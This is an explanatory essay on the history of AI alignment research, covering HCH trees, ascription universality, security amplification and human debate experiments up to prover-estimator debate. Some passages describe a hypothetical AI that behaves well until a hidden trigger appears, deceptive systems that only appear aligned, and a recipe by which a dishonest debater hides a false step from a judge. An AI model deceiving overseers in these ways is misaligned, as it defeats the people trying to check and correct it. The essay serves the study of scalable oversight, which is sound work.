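The film study shows signs of such mistakes. Ought found that participants generally leaned towards believing claims, and their average estimate was above 50 per cent for most steps, even when the claim was false. Voting increases errors when a typical judge is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of five judges has a 40 per cent chance of rejecting a false step, the majority rejects it only 32 per cent of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure further. This may be why Ought got its best results by relying on the most sceptical judge on each step instead of the average one.

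People who know far more than Ought's judges did also share mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that if many research results have correlated uncertainties, and whoever combines them misjudges how strong the correlation is, the conclusion can be badly flawed even if none of them is wrong. It lists biases shared by human researchers as one cause.

More practice and clearer instructions might prevent some shared mistakes, such as overlooking missing evidence. But they would have done little to help the judges in the high-school activists example, who had all read the same two quotations about kids and brats. Those judges needed to see the remark, elsewhere in the review, that one of the activists had graduated from college.

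## The dispute over whether HCH can match any line of reasoning, 2019–2021

Ought's judges could have settled the claim about the activists if they had seen one more sentence of the review. A year earlier, in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano had raised a problem that more reading might not fix. He asked whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works well even though people fundamentally can't understand it.

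The question matters most for supervising AI systems. Suppose engineers train a system to write original fiction, and it copies passages from an obscure novel. A supervisor who has never read the novel may reward the copying as good writing, although the system in some sense knows where the passages came from. She needs to know, or be able to find out, whatever the system knows, and being cleverer than the system may not be enough. Christiano calls a supervisor with this ability "universal", and he hoped that some version of HCH would qualify.

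### What a program knows

Affable had shown that a tree can run any program by asking questions, but a tree can run a program without learning what the program knows. Christiano imagines a program that returns 1 when given 113327, and would have returned 0 if that number had smaller factors. In that sense, the program knows that 113327 is prime. Workers who run it step by step will also get 1, but they can't answer "Is 113327 prime?" unless they realise what the 1 means. A universal tree has to be able to answer that question.

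Christiano therefore needs a way to ascribe beliefs to programs that can't state them. He considers every reasonable way of doing so. For example, we can assume a chess program is trying to win, and infer from its moves what it must believe about the position. Or we can assume it is trying to play like a person, and infer what it must believe about people. For the tree, we ask it questions and treat its answers as its beliefs.

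He does not define "reasonable" exactly, and calls this the biggest source of informality in his proposal. Roughly, the interpreter must not do the hard work. For example, a program that answers "yes" to everything will answer "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but anyone who concludes that it knows this is crediting it with the work of mathematicians.

One commenter objected that nobody can work out the beliefs of an imperfectly rational agent from its behaviour alone, so the interpreter ends up deciding what the agent believes. Someone also asked whether a program that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition. Christiano answered that he wasn't assuming there was any fact of the matter about a system's beliefs. He said people could claim that an addition program has opinions about what pleases God, but a tree could easily do better than such arbitrary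 beliefs. In his view, only a program that does real work to make its beliefs accurate is hard to match.

### The condition for epistemic dominance

Even if the tree is much better informed than the program, it can't estimate every quantity more accurately, so that is too strict a test of being better informed. Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of rain at 50 per cent, and one then learns that clouds are gathering and raises her estimate to 70 per cent. If the day stays dry, her estimate was less accurate than the other forecaster's, even though she was better informed.

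Christiano instead asks whom a third party would trust. His condition is

E[X | Φ(E¹, E²)] = E[E¹[X] | Φ(E¹, E²)]

Here X is any quantity with a limited range, such as one that equals 1 if a bridge is safe and 0 if it isn't. E¹ stands for the tree's estimates, E² for the program's, and E for those of an onlooker who compares the two. The vertical bar means "given that", and Φ is any simple fact about the two sets of estimates. The condition means that, whichever such fact the onlooker learns, her estimate of X equals the estimate she then expects from the tree. If this holds for every X and every Φ, the tree's beliefs dominate the program's.

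For example, suppose she learns that the tree gives the bridge a 90 per cent chance of being safe and the program gives it 20 per cent. To meet the condition, she must also say 90 per cent. If she said 70, she would be treating the program's opinion as evidence about the bridge that the tree had not considered.

Christiano also restricts Φ to facts that are "open in the product topology". In effect, someone must be able to confirm each fact from a finite number of estimates, each known to a finite number of decimal places. He considered a restriction like this necessary to avoid paradoxes when X depends on what the tree itself believes.

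No single tree can dominate every program, because there is always a more complicated program. Christiano therefore lets the tree grow with the program C, and writes A[C] for the question-answerer that has to match C. A[C] epistemically dominates C if its stated beliefs dominate the beliefs that any reasonable method ascribes to C. The family A is ascription universal if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every program C.

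The definition depends heavily on who the onlooker is. One commenter pointed out that if X is a random number the onlooker has just thought of, she knows it and the tree doesn't, so the condition fails. The commenter suggested a weaker condition, that once the onlooker hears the tree's estimate of X, nothing else about the tree or the program should change her mind.

Christiano showed that this doesn't solve the problem. To put his counterexample in terms of envelopes, suppose the tree knows that one envelope contains £10 and another £90, but only the onlooker knows that the second is the prize. The tree estimates the prize at £50. If the onlooker then hears the program's estimate for the second envelope, she changes her estimate of the prize to £90, even though the program had no information that the tree lacked.

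This is a problem for trees whose workers read very little, because an observer with years of training knows things that never come up in their short exchanges. Christiano suggested judging such trees from the viewpoint of someone who knows less. A commenter asked why anyone should trust that viewpoint over their own. Christiano answered that if your knowledge of chemistry is the only reason you don't expect an AI system to turn out well, you should still be fairly happy, although the system might cause a disaster that any chemist could foresee. He attributed this oddity to his definition, which he expected to replace.

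### Bob's eyes, and a table without labels

Christiano was mainly interested in programs that search for a simpler program, f, that answers past questions correctly, and then use f to answer new ones. In his easiest example, f makes a short series of deductions from rules such as those of poker and "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". Suppose f advises a player whether to call Bob's bets. It outputs only "call" or "fold", but it first concludes that Bob is bluffing, and a universal tree has to know that too.

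The workers can find out by using Bayes' rule, which says how far to change one's confidence in a claim by comparing how well the claim and its rivals predict the evidence. Suppose they start with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the rule about Bob's eyes, because f came from a search through many possible rules. The rule says that 80 per cent of twitches mean a bluff, while without it the workers would guess 50 per cent. In sixty past hands with a twitch, Bob was bluffing in 48. The rule makes this record

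(0.8⁴⁸ × 0.2¹²) / 0.5⁶⁰ ≈ 105,000

times as likely as guessing does, so the odds become about 105 to 1 in its favour. After only twenty hands with the same success rate, they would still be about 21 to 1 against.

This calculation suits a tree because each past hand is a self-contained question, and other workers can multiply the results. Once the workers trust the rule, they can follow f's deductions in a new hand and conclude that Bob is bluffing.

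It is harder if f doesn't use concepts that people recognise. For example, f might make predictions by simulating every atom in a room containing Alice and Bob. Workers could follow the simulation, but it would give them only the positions of atoms, not the fact that Alice is annoyed. They would have to find what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, which connects facts about atoms with facts about people. He hoped that finding one wouldn't be much harder than finding f, because f could only have predicted facts about people if its physics already contained part of the connection.

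In his most difficult example, f predicts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a large table. Each row and column stands for an unknown fact about the world, and each entry gives the chance that two of these facts are both true. The entries must be consistent. For instance, if a drought and an import ban together imply a food shortage, the chance of a drought and a ban can't exceed the chance of a drought and a shortage. The program chooses one consistent table by a mathematical rule and reports only the entry for the stock market. The rows are unlabelled, so the table may contain an excellent estimate of the chance of drought that nobody knows how to find.

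Christiano thought that a sufficiently sophisticated Bayesian reasoner could recover the labels. If one set of labels explains both why the entries have to be consistent in these ways and why the predictions succeed, it is more plausible than two separate explanations. But he called this discussion "pretty speculative" and said he had no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that applied to it. Workers would also need some way to narrow the search, because there are about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to match 100 rows with 100 candidate facts.

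He was less worried about programs that design other programs. If f has good reasons to trust its successor, a tree that knows what f knows will understand those reasons. He worried more about methods that "just work" for no reason anyone could give.

### Advice that no person could find

To make such searches possible, Christiano gave his trees help that real workers don't have. In one version, HCH scores every possible piece of advice by how much it would help with a question, then answers the question using the highest-scoring advice. If the advice can be up to 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters of text, there are more than 10³⁰¹ possibilities. People could never score them all, so in practice a trained model would have to do the searching.

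Christiano's conjecture about budgets concerns trees of this kind. He hoped that for some constant k, HCH with advice and a budget of kn would dominate HCH with a budget of n and no advice. If the conjecture is true, much of the tree's ability may come from the advice. The advice might supply the labels for the table, for example, so workers would only have to check that they fit. That would be useful for supervising AI, but it wouldn't show that people in short sessions could find the labels themselves. Christiano also thought that none of the practical versions he listed was plausibly universal without some further mechanism.

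### A threshold, and reasons to stay near it

The case for expecting universality from people rests partly on an analogy with computers. A machine that can only add will never do anything else, however long it runs, but a machine doesn't need to be very sophisticated to run any program, given enough time and memory. The argument supposes that people have a similar threshold of ability, above which more time and more copies are enough to think through anything, and below which a group eventually stops improving however large it gets. Yudkowsky doubted that people with an IQ of 90 and one day each were above this threshold. Shorter sessions might put even very capable people below it.

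In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano gives a reason for keeping workers as close to the threshold as possible. He wants them to be corrigible, meaning that they cooperate honestly with the group and help it correct mistakes. But certain messages, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project, might make a worker stop cooperating. Replacing her with ten copies doesn't help if all ten see the same argument. Security amplification is the problem of combining corrigible workers into a group that is harder to attack in this way than any one of them. Christiano proposes breaking up the group's input so that nobody sees a message complicated enough to contain an attack.

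He measures the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

where µ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person would choose Q if asked for a question at random. With logarithms to base 2, a question with a one-in-a-million chance has a complexity of about 20 bits. Christiano supposes that half of the time, this person first thinks of a larger question and then chooses one of its subquestions. A subquestion that could have come from many larger questions is then fairly likely, and so counts as simple. "When did this event happen?" might help to answer whether the event caused the Great Depression, or whether it was a result of the Spanish flu.

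Suppose every larger question has sixteen subquestions. The probability of choosing a particular subquestion is then at least the total probability of all the larger questions that lead to it, divided by 32. If 64 equally likely questions lead to it, it is at least twice as likely as any one of them, and so at least one bit simpler. If only eight do, the calculation doesn't guarantee that it is simpler. Making the subquestion self-contained is therefore not enough, because the worker must also be unable to guess which larger question it came from.

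Christiano hoped that questions could be split until each was simple enough to be safe. He was fairly comfortable assuming that 100 million random questions (about 27 bits of complexity) would contain no attack, but not that 10³⁰ (about 100 bits) would contain none. He estimated that ten people could write about two million questions a year, so 100 million would take them fifty years. He thought that testers who looked for attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would, so a realistic test could be much smaller.

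People lose some abilities when they see only simple questions. Christiano discusses the case, raised by the researcher Wei Dai, of a translator who has learned French from many examples. The translator may be able to use this knowledge only by reading a whole sentence and seeing what comes to mind. If no worker is allowed to read the whole sentence, the translation will get worse. After enough rounds of splitting, the workers may be unable to use any French, and only able to suggest consulting a dictionary.

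Christiano proposed to keep splitting anyway. The tree would fail to dominate one of its own members, because a single translator would know things about the sentence that were unavailable to the tree. He hoped that it could make up for such losses by learning from outside sources, including human experts. He considered it a key question whether enough copies of these restricted workers would become arbitrarily capable or get stuck. If they would become arbitrarily capable, a table of human answers to simple questions, consulted often enough, could produce arbitrarily sophisticated reasoning.

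Christiano acknowledged in *Towards formalizing universality* that limiting how much people read stops them from using know-how that requires longer inputs, and so violates universality. Yudkowsky had complained more broadly in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that he could see no consistent set of choices that would make the whole scheme work. Some message length may keep the workers safe and still let them use enough of what they know, but Christiano didn't identify one.

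### Using the tree to check itself

A tree made up entirely of safe workers may still be unsafe. Christiano worried that in a tree of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the ideas people were most prone to pass on would spread, whether or not they were true or harmless. In a companion post on consequentialism within HCH, meaning processes in the tree that pursue their own goals, he proposed having the tree check its own work. A filter searches for the best argument that a piece of work is dangerous, then evaluates whether that argument is good enough to reject the work. It does this three times and uses the majority result.

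Suppose one piece of work in a million goes wrong at random, and each check is ten times as large, so it goes wrong ten times in a million. At least two of the three checks then go wrong about three times in ten billion. This assumes the checks fail independently, but an input that reliably misleads the workers would mislead all three, just as some quotations misled all of Ought's judges.

For such inputs, Christiano relied on universality. If some process inside the tree is trying to trick the filter, the process has information about why its trick should work, so a universal filter would have that information too. This argument explains why universality would be valuable, but it isn't an independent reason to think that HCH has it.

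A commenter on Christiano's approach pointed out that workers who see only fragments can still carry out any program together, including a harmful one, even if no fragment could corrupt any of them. Christiano later added a note to another post on security amplification, conceding that breaking messages into fragments clearly couldn't work on its own. He still considered the basic approach plausible.

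### Ramanujan's houses

In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), a forum user called zhukeepa tested the idea on Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician famous for sudden flashes of insight. A friend once gave Ramanujan a puzzle about a street of 50 to 500 houses, numbered from 1 to n. The house numbers on one side of house x add up to the same total as those on the other side. The task is to find n and x.

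A tree could solve this without any insight. The condition simplifies to x² = n(n + 1)/2, so 451 workers could each take one possible street length and check whether n(n + 1)/2 is a square number. Only n = 288 works, which gives x = 204.

Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction, an expression with fractions nested inside fractions, which solved the puzzle for streets of every length. One that does this is

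√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)))

Stopping after one, two, three or more of the nested fractions gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. In every second fraction, starting with 3/2, the top is 2n + 1 and the bottom is 2x. So 99/70 gives a street of 49 houses with x = 35, and 577/408 gives a street of 288 houses with x = 204.

When his friend asked how he had done it, Ramanujan said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction. He then asked himself which one, and the answer came to him. His account contains no steps that someone else could break into subquestions. Zhukeepa accepted that explicit reasoning can verify Ramanujan's results, since mathematicians have proved nearly all of them. But no mathematician since seems to have reasoned as Ramanujan did, so zhukeepa saw no reason to think written questions and answers could reproduce his intuitions.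 If an AI theorem-prover worked in the same way, HCH would need whatever knowledge the prover had.

This is a good reason for doubt, though it doesn't show that a tree would fail. There have been relatively few mathematicians since Ramanujan, and most haven't been trying to reproduce his way of thinking.

A commenter raised a separate objection about how large a budget HCH would need. HCH might have to analyze the theorem-prover to work out why it succeeds, which could require new theories, such as how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Christiano hoped that a tree would need only a constant multiple of the other system's budget. If that multiple is ten, the tree needs ten million calls to match a system with a budget of one million. If the tree's budget has to grow with the square of the other system's, it needs a trillion calls. The commenter thought that the required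 budget might grow faster than any fixed power of the other system's.

### Trust based on a track record

Christiano replied that a universal reasoner can use an intuition simply because it works. A worker can check how often Ramanujan's claims have turned out to be true without sharing his intuitions. If the record is excellent, the tree has good reason to believe his next claim. Christiano compared this to using a computer to fit a straight line to data. This is much easier than choosing the line by hand, but he thought the procedure probably didn't know anything its user didn't. The tree has to know what facts a system knows, which can be much less work than understanding everything the system does.

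The reply is convincing for claims like those the tree has already checked, but weaker if the same intuitions also suggest things that nobody can check. The source of those intuitions may be right about everything, or only about what people can verify. Both possibilities predict a perfect record on the checked claims, so even 3,900 confirmed results can't help the tree choose between them. The tree has to decide which was more plausible to begin with.

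Christiano thought the simpler possibility, that the source is generally right, could start out more plausible. A commenter worried that the alternative might still have a probability of almost 50 per cent, which would be dangerous for a tree that must make many such judgements. Christiano asked where the 50 per cent came from. But even if the tree were 90 per cent sure of each source, the chance that ten unrelated sources were all trustworthy would be only 35 per cent.

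He thought that being wrong about a source would usually not be catastrophic, but that it would be if the source had goals of its own and told the truth to earn trust it could exploit later. In a companion post, he imagined an AI system that behaves well until it learns that someone has factored a particular enormous number. Nobody can factor that number yet, so testers can't trigger the bad behaviour, and the system's record stays perfect. To epistemically dominate the system, the tree would have to know what was going on inside it.

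A track record is therefore enough reason to trust Ramanujan, who presumably didn't intend to deceive anyone, but not the AI systems that worried Christiano most. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he later founded, took a stricter approach. An account of its research describes a method that never relies on the observed behaviour of a model, or even of its components, partly to deal with models that only appear to be aligned.

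### Objections to the definition

Hubinger pointed out that a system could satisfy the definition and still be dangerous. For example, training could turn a search for opportunities to deceive people into a table that lists what to do in each situation. The search had beliefs, but nobody would ascribe any to the table, so a supervisor could dominate the table without discovering the plan to deceive. Hubinger concluded that the condition should cover the whole training process. Christiano agreed that the whole process was what mattered and said his own examples were about training processes. He also thought Hubinger's version of the definition was probably better in the long run. It compares what a system says it believes with everything else people could ascribe to the same system, instead of with other programs.

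In 2020 the researcher Adam Shimi wrote a long explanation of ascription universality, because he had seen researchers praise the idea but hardly anyone discuss it. He thought Christiano's main contribution was posing the problem of finding a good definition, and that the formula was only a partial answer. Shimi first took the definition's reliance on an onlooker to mean that risks people can't see don't matter. Hubinger reminded him that the onlooker has to keep trusting the tree whatever finite information she receives about the two sets of beliefs. The condition then seemed much stronger to Shimi, but he still wasn't sure it was strong enough.

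The argument that a universal tree must understand why a successful program works assumes that every good method has a fairly simple explanation. Shimi noticed this assumption and believed it to be true. Christiano didn't expect every good method to have a clean argument for it, and thought that where one exists, it might be much longer than the method itself. If he is right, trees will sometimes have to rely on a track record alone, even when the source might be deceiving them. Long arguments also caused trouble in later experiments on debate, where judges couldn't find the faulty step.

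Nobody appears to have proved or disproved that HCH is ascription universal, with or without advice. A proof would first need an exact definition of "reasonable". Hubinger's complexity results from 2020 show what a tree can compute when someone supplies the method, but not whether it can discover the knowledge another program contains. Ought's experiments don't test universality either, because participants worked on material an ordinary reader or programmer could understand with enough time.

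*Universality and the “Filter”* (2021), written under Hubinger's mentorship, refined the definition to explain a method for analysing the risks of HCH's outputs. It kept part of Christiano's formalism unchanged and left the conjecture about HCH open. Interest in security amplification also seems to have faded. A reader who later searched the forum LessWrong found only one passing reference in three years to either the term or Christiano's method of splitting up messages.

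## Arguments whose faulty step no judge can find, 2019–2025

In the second half of 2019, Christiano and a team at OpenAI worked on a practical version of his question about supervisors. They wanted rules that would let someone who doesn't know a subject get correct answers from experts, even if one of the experts is trying to mislead her. *Writeup*, a 2020 account of this work by Beth Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between two people who understood the question well. One honestly defended the correct answer, the other defended a clearly worse one, and a judge who knew less had to choose between them. Barnes later told the podcast AXRP (2021) that debate is "pretty closely related" to amplification and distillation.

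Team members and paid contractors debated puzzles from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little calculation. In one puzzle, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the solver has to work out what happens to the water level. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. The judges had to deal with unfamiliar concepts, whereas Ought's judges could have settled their questions by reading a film review. That brings the task closer to the difficulty of Christiano's relativity textbook.

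The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. It set the target this high because debate is supposed to give honest experts a systematic advantage, which a small improvement over guessing wouldn't show. It also dropped its early plan to compare judges statistically with baselines, so most of its evidence is individual debates that went wrong.

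### Rules for dishonest experts

In the first debates, the experts took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. Judges were unreliable even when they were clever, motivated, able to talk to the experts and willing to spend about an hour. The dishonest expert could ignore an awkward question, pretend not to understand it, or reply with a new question, which made it hard for the honest expert to keep the judge's attention on the weak part of the argument.

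Free-form arguments also failed to help judges in two later studies of difficult reading questions. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one convincing argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments didn't make judges who hadn't read the full text more accurate. The group's follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, and judges still did about as well without arguments as with them. These results are evidence against showing a judge two short opposing essays. They are less informative about debates that narrow a dispute to one small claim, which OpenAI's team tried next.

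In the new format, each expert supported an answer with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then objected to the other's claims. One disputed objection became the topic of the next round. The judge decided the whole debate on the last round, which was supposed to concern something narrow enough for her to understand. The team added more rules over 2019 and 2020 as dishonest experts found ways around the existing ones.

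| What went wrong | Rule the team introduced |
|---|---|
| The dishonest expert dodged questions | Experts list separate claims, and each round deals with one dispute |
| Whoever framed the problem first had an advantage | Both experts write their arguments at the same time |
| A phrase changed its meaning between rounds | Experts can cross-examine each other about earlier statements |
| Each claim was true, but together they were misleading | Experts can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
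| An expert kept returning to the same question | Choosing the next topic costs points |
| Overconfident experts won most of the time | Scores depend on the probabilities that experts state |

Cross-examination deals with a trick that is easy to see in arithmetic. Suppose the dishonest expert says there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. She claims there are three between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. She lists 2, 3 and 5 if the honest expert challenges the first claim, and 5 and 7 if he challenges the second. Each claim is true on some reading of "between", but she has counted 5 twice.

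Under the new rule, the honest expert can ask an earlier copy of his opponent what "between" means. The copy doesn't know which claim the expert will challenge, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. Engineers could save a copy of an AI system after every statement. For human debaters, the team either replayed the debate from the earlier point or brought in a teammate who had seen only the debate up to then. The lack of context that people have in a tree is useful here, because it keeps them from adjusting their answers to suit the later argument.

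If a claim is 98 per cent likely to be true, an expert who puts it at 99.99 per cent will look better than an honest one who says 98 in 98 debates out of 100. One remedy is to score each expert by the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever turns out to be true. The overconfident expert then gains about 0.02 points on her opponent in each of the 98 debates but loses 5.3 in each of the other two, so the honest expert finishes more than eight points ahead.

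Some judges hired online were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the team began to screen them. It accepted people who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, since a judge who knew physics wouldn't have needed the debate.

### One error in a hundred steps

Barnes found a more serious difficulty while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting out of pipes. As the dishonest expert, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther than another. As the honest expert, she was fairly sure this was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

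In *Debate update*, a second report from 2020, Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both experts know the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain an error, but neither knows where. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest expert could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

They give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose the expert wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that both experts consider equally likely to be true or false, and makes two claims:

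1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, the first claim is false, but the second counts as true because its condition isn't met. If A is true, the second claim is false because F is false. Exactly one of the two claims is therefore false, and nobody knows which. She can then split each claim in the same way, using new statements that nobody can settle. Seven rounds produce 128 claims, of which exactly one is false. In physics, she looks for claims that would probably be true if her answer were right, would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong, and sound like something an honest expert would say.

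Suppose an argument has 100 steps and an error in one of them, but its location is unknown. The honest expert can challenge any step, but he has only a 1 per cent chance of picking the faulty one. The other 99 per cent of the time, the judge finds the challenged step sound, and the dishonest expert wins the debate even though her conclusion is unsupported.

The judge also learns very little from a step that turns out to be fine. Suppose she begins by thinking that the argument is equally likely to be sound throughout or to contain one hidden error. If she checks k different steps and finds nothing wrong, the probability that the argument is sound is

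100 / (200 − k)

| Steps checked without finding an error | Probability that the argument is sound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 50.3% |
| 10 | 52.6% |
| 50 | 66.7% |
| 89 | 90.1% |

The judge has to check 89 of the 100 steps to be 90 per cent confident, and about 889,000 steps if the argument has a million. A judge who could check that many would hardly need a debate, because, as Barnes and Christiano point out, the experts could write out their arguments in full and have someone check every step.

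### Whether the judge could reject such arguments on sight

An obvious answer is to let the honest expert say that the whole argument looks suspicious. Barnes and Christiano think this might work in one of their own examples, where the dishonest expert argues that a huge number has no prime factors because there are none below some number X and none above it. Finding the factors is extremely hard, but proving that they exist is much easier, so a judge could learn to distrust an argument that uses the harder method.

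Physicists often have reasons that are harder to pass on. An expert may distrust an approach because, after hundreds of problems, it feels messy, but a judge without that experience can't tell his intuition from a bluff. Honest arguments can also look much like obfuscated ones. The team wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics, and each had around twenty or thirty steps with much of the tree still missing. In one, the largest disagreement at the end of any branch was between confidence levels of about 100 per cent and 96 per cent. The judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step to side with the honest expert, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

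This evidence comes mainly from arguments the team built and examined itself. A reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, and the team hadn't tested this systematically. The formal recipe shows that obfuscated arguments are possible, but not how often a skilled physicist would miss the flaw in one.

Barnes and Christiano gave up a large part of their original hope for debate. Irving and colleagues had proved their PSPACE result only for perfect players, who would always know where the error was. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with limited players, judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for a single error or if it would fail only if it contained many errors. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

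### Trees that check one path, and trees that do all the work

The same weakness affects any tree that decides a large question by examining one small part of it. In Ought's Most Interesting Branch game, the honest expert had to know where the malicious expert's case was weakest, but he doesn't know this when the argument is obfuscated. Ought's film study avoided this problem because people judged every step, so even if an argument had a hundred steps, someone would receive the faulty one. But that person would have to recognise it, and a clever opponent will have filled the argument with claims that even experts can't settle.

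Barnes and Christiano's result doesn't refute the factored cognition hypothesis, because an answer may have a good argument made of small steps even when a judge who samples a few of those steps can't tell the argument from a bad one.

The problem is also less serious when well-meaning workers build the whole argument, as in factored generation. They want an answer, so they have no reason to prefer subquestions that nobody can settle. If a worker is asked whether the huge number has a factor below X, she can say she doesn't know, and the worker who asked can try another approach. Because somebody does every step, a second group can also repeat the work and compare results. Honest people still make mistakes that are hard to find, though they don't deliberately place them where others are unlikely to look. Ought's 41 relay players failed to remove one faulty line of code, and Barnes and Christiano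 mention mathematical proofs that people believed for years before someone found the error.

Distillation brings the difficulty back, because a trained model then answers the subquestions and nobody sees the work below them. In the discussion under *Debate update*, Barnes explained that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a way of splitting the problem that includes questions the model can't answer. A supervisor who doesn't unpack the entire tree can't always tell whether the top-level answer rests on good subanswers or guesses.

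### Letting the second expert admit ignorance

One way to prevent obfuscation is to have the first debater write out the full argument in advance, as in the protocols that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in 2023. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, explains that this may be impractical because an argument people can judge may be far too long for an AI system to write, even if the system needs only a few steps to reach its answer. If the argument's length grew with the cube of the number of steps the system took, a system that took a thousand steps would have to write out a billion.

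Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead change what the second debater has to do. He no longer has to find the error, only to say how likely it is to be in each place. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. The first debater, called the prover, gives an answer, and the second, called the estimator, states how likely the claim under debate is to be true.
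2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. The debaters repeat the last three steps until a person can judge the remaining claim directly.

In each round, the prover gains points if the estimator's probabilities move in the direction she predicted and loses points if they move the other way. In the last round, the human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

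Consider the 100-step argument again, and suppose for simplicity that the prover presents all the steps at once. The estimator says that each step is 99 per cent likely to be sound and that exactly one is wrong, so the conclusion has no support. To win points, the prover must find a step where 99 per cent is the wrong number. Suppose she picks one and says that his estimate is too low. If the step is sound, she gains 0.01, and if it is the faulty one, she loses 0.99. Since she doesn't know where the error is either, her average gain is

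0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Her own ignorance, which protected her in the older kind of debate, now stops her from profiting.

A dishonest estimator can use the same tactic against a sound argument. He again says that one of the 100 steps must be wrong, although all of them are right. The prover knows they are all right, but she can win only 0.01 by showing that any particular step is sound, so he can deny a true conclusion and lose almost nothing.

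### The theorem and what it assumes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need arguments in which small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. They call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. If all 100 steps of an argument are necessary, ρ is 100, because a 1 per cent doubt about each step can add up to certainty that one is wrong. Their example of a more stable argument is a count of scientific studies. If 40 of 60 studies report that a drug works, ten of the 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. ρ is then 4, so a 1 per cent doubt about each study creates at most a 4 per cent doubt about the majority.

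The theorem has two parts. For a debate with d levels of splitting, an honest prover who can answer every subclaim correctly, and whose argument is ρ-stable, can expect a reward of at least

1 / ρᵈ⁺¹

whatever the estimator does. And for any prover, there is an estimator who limits her average reward to

(probability that her answer is correct) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is an error term that becomes smaller as the estimator uses more computing power. A prover who is right only 80 per cent of the time will therefore earn less than one who is always right, as long as η is small enough. Only the first part depends on stability. Without it, a correct argument may lose, but an honest estimator can still hold his own against a false one.

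Stability also determines how many debates engineers must run to get a useful training signal. This number is ρᵈ, ignoring constant factors, where d is the number of levels in the argument. If a chain of 128 necessary steps splits in two at each of seven levels, ρ is 2 and the number is 128, so debate saves nothing over checking every step. Suppose instead that every claim rests on five true pieces of evidence, any three of which are enough. Then ρ is 5/3, and a four-level argument has 625 pieces of evidence at the bottom but needs only about eight debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suspect that mathematical proofs may be too fragile for their method, and suggest having a computer check those.

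The estimator is the least practical part of the scheme. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable one exists and needs only somewhat more computing power than the prover, but they can't run their procedure for constructing it because that requires knowing the correct answers. Engineers would have to hope that ordinary training produces something similar. The limit on the estimator's size also contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims, a billion for ten and 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a hundred, so provers have to split claims into only a few parts at a time.

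Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend experiments with language models but report none, and nobody appears to have published a test of the protocol with people. One commenter doubted that the result should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments, while another thought it should, unless the estimator proves too inefficient in practice.

Provers could make an argument more stable by adding evidence for each claim and taking a vote. But this is safe only if the pieces of evidence are independent, and the protocol doesn't check whether they are. If all 40 favourable drug studies relied on the same faulty blood test, that one mistake would overturn them all.

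## How the results of the human experiments were read, 2020–2022

Evans's January 2020 post announcing Ought's film study listed changes that should improve the results, including larger trees, more kinds of evidence and different instructions for the judges. Wei Dai later asked in a comment whether this was Ought's final update on factored cognition. The results did not seem very conclusive to him, and Ought had talked about further experiments. He asked what had happened and what it implied for safety schemes that depend on splitting up problems.

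Ought (2020) had partly answered him that October, when it mentioned wrapping up its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, before the film study came out. After the film study, Ought's list of its reports, *Updates*, covers fundraising, a forecasting tool and software for language models, but no further experiments on human workers. Ought never reported whether larger trees or better instructions would have raised the judges' accuracy above 69 per cent.

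### Why Ought moved on

The forecasting tool was called Elicit. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) explains the move mainly by cost. Ought wanted to make good reasoning abundant, and human work was too expensive for that. It did not claim that its experiments had shown whether splitting up work succeeds. It expected that models trained to imitate people probably wouldn't go far beyond human ability, and that training on feedback would be hard to use for forecasts that take years to resolve. It thought doing better would probably require factored cognition, factored evaluation or debate, which it described as "yet unproven".

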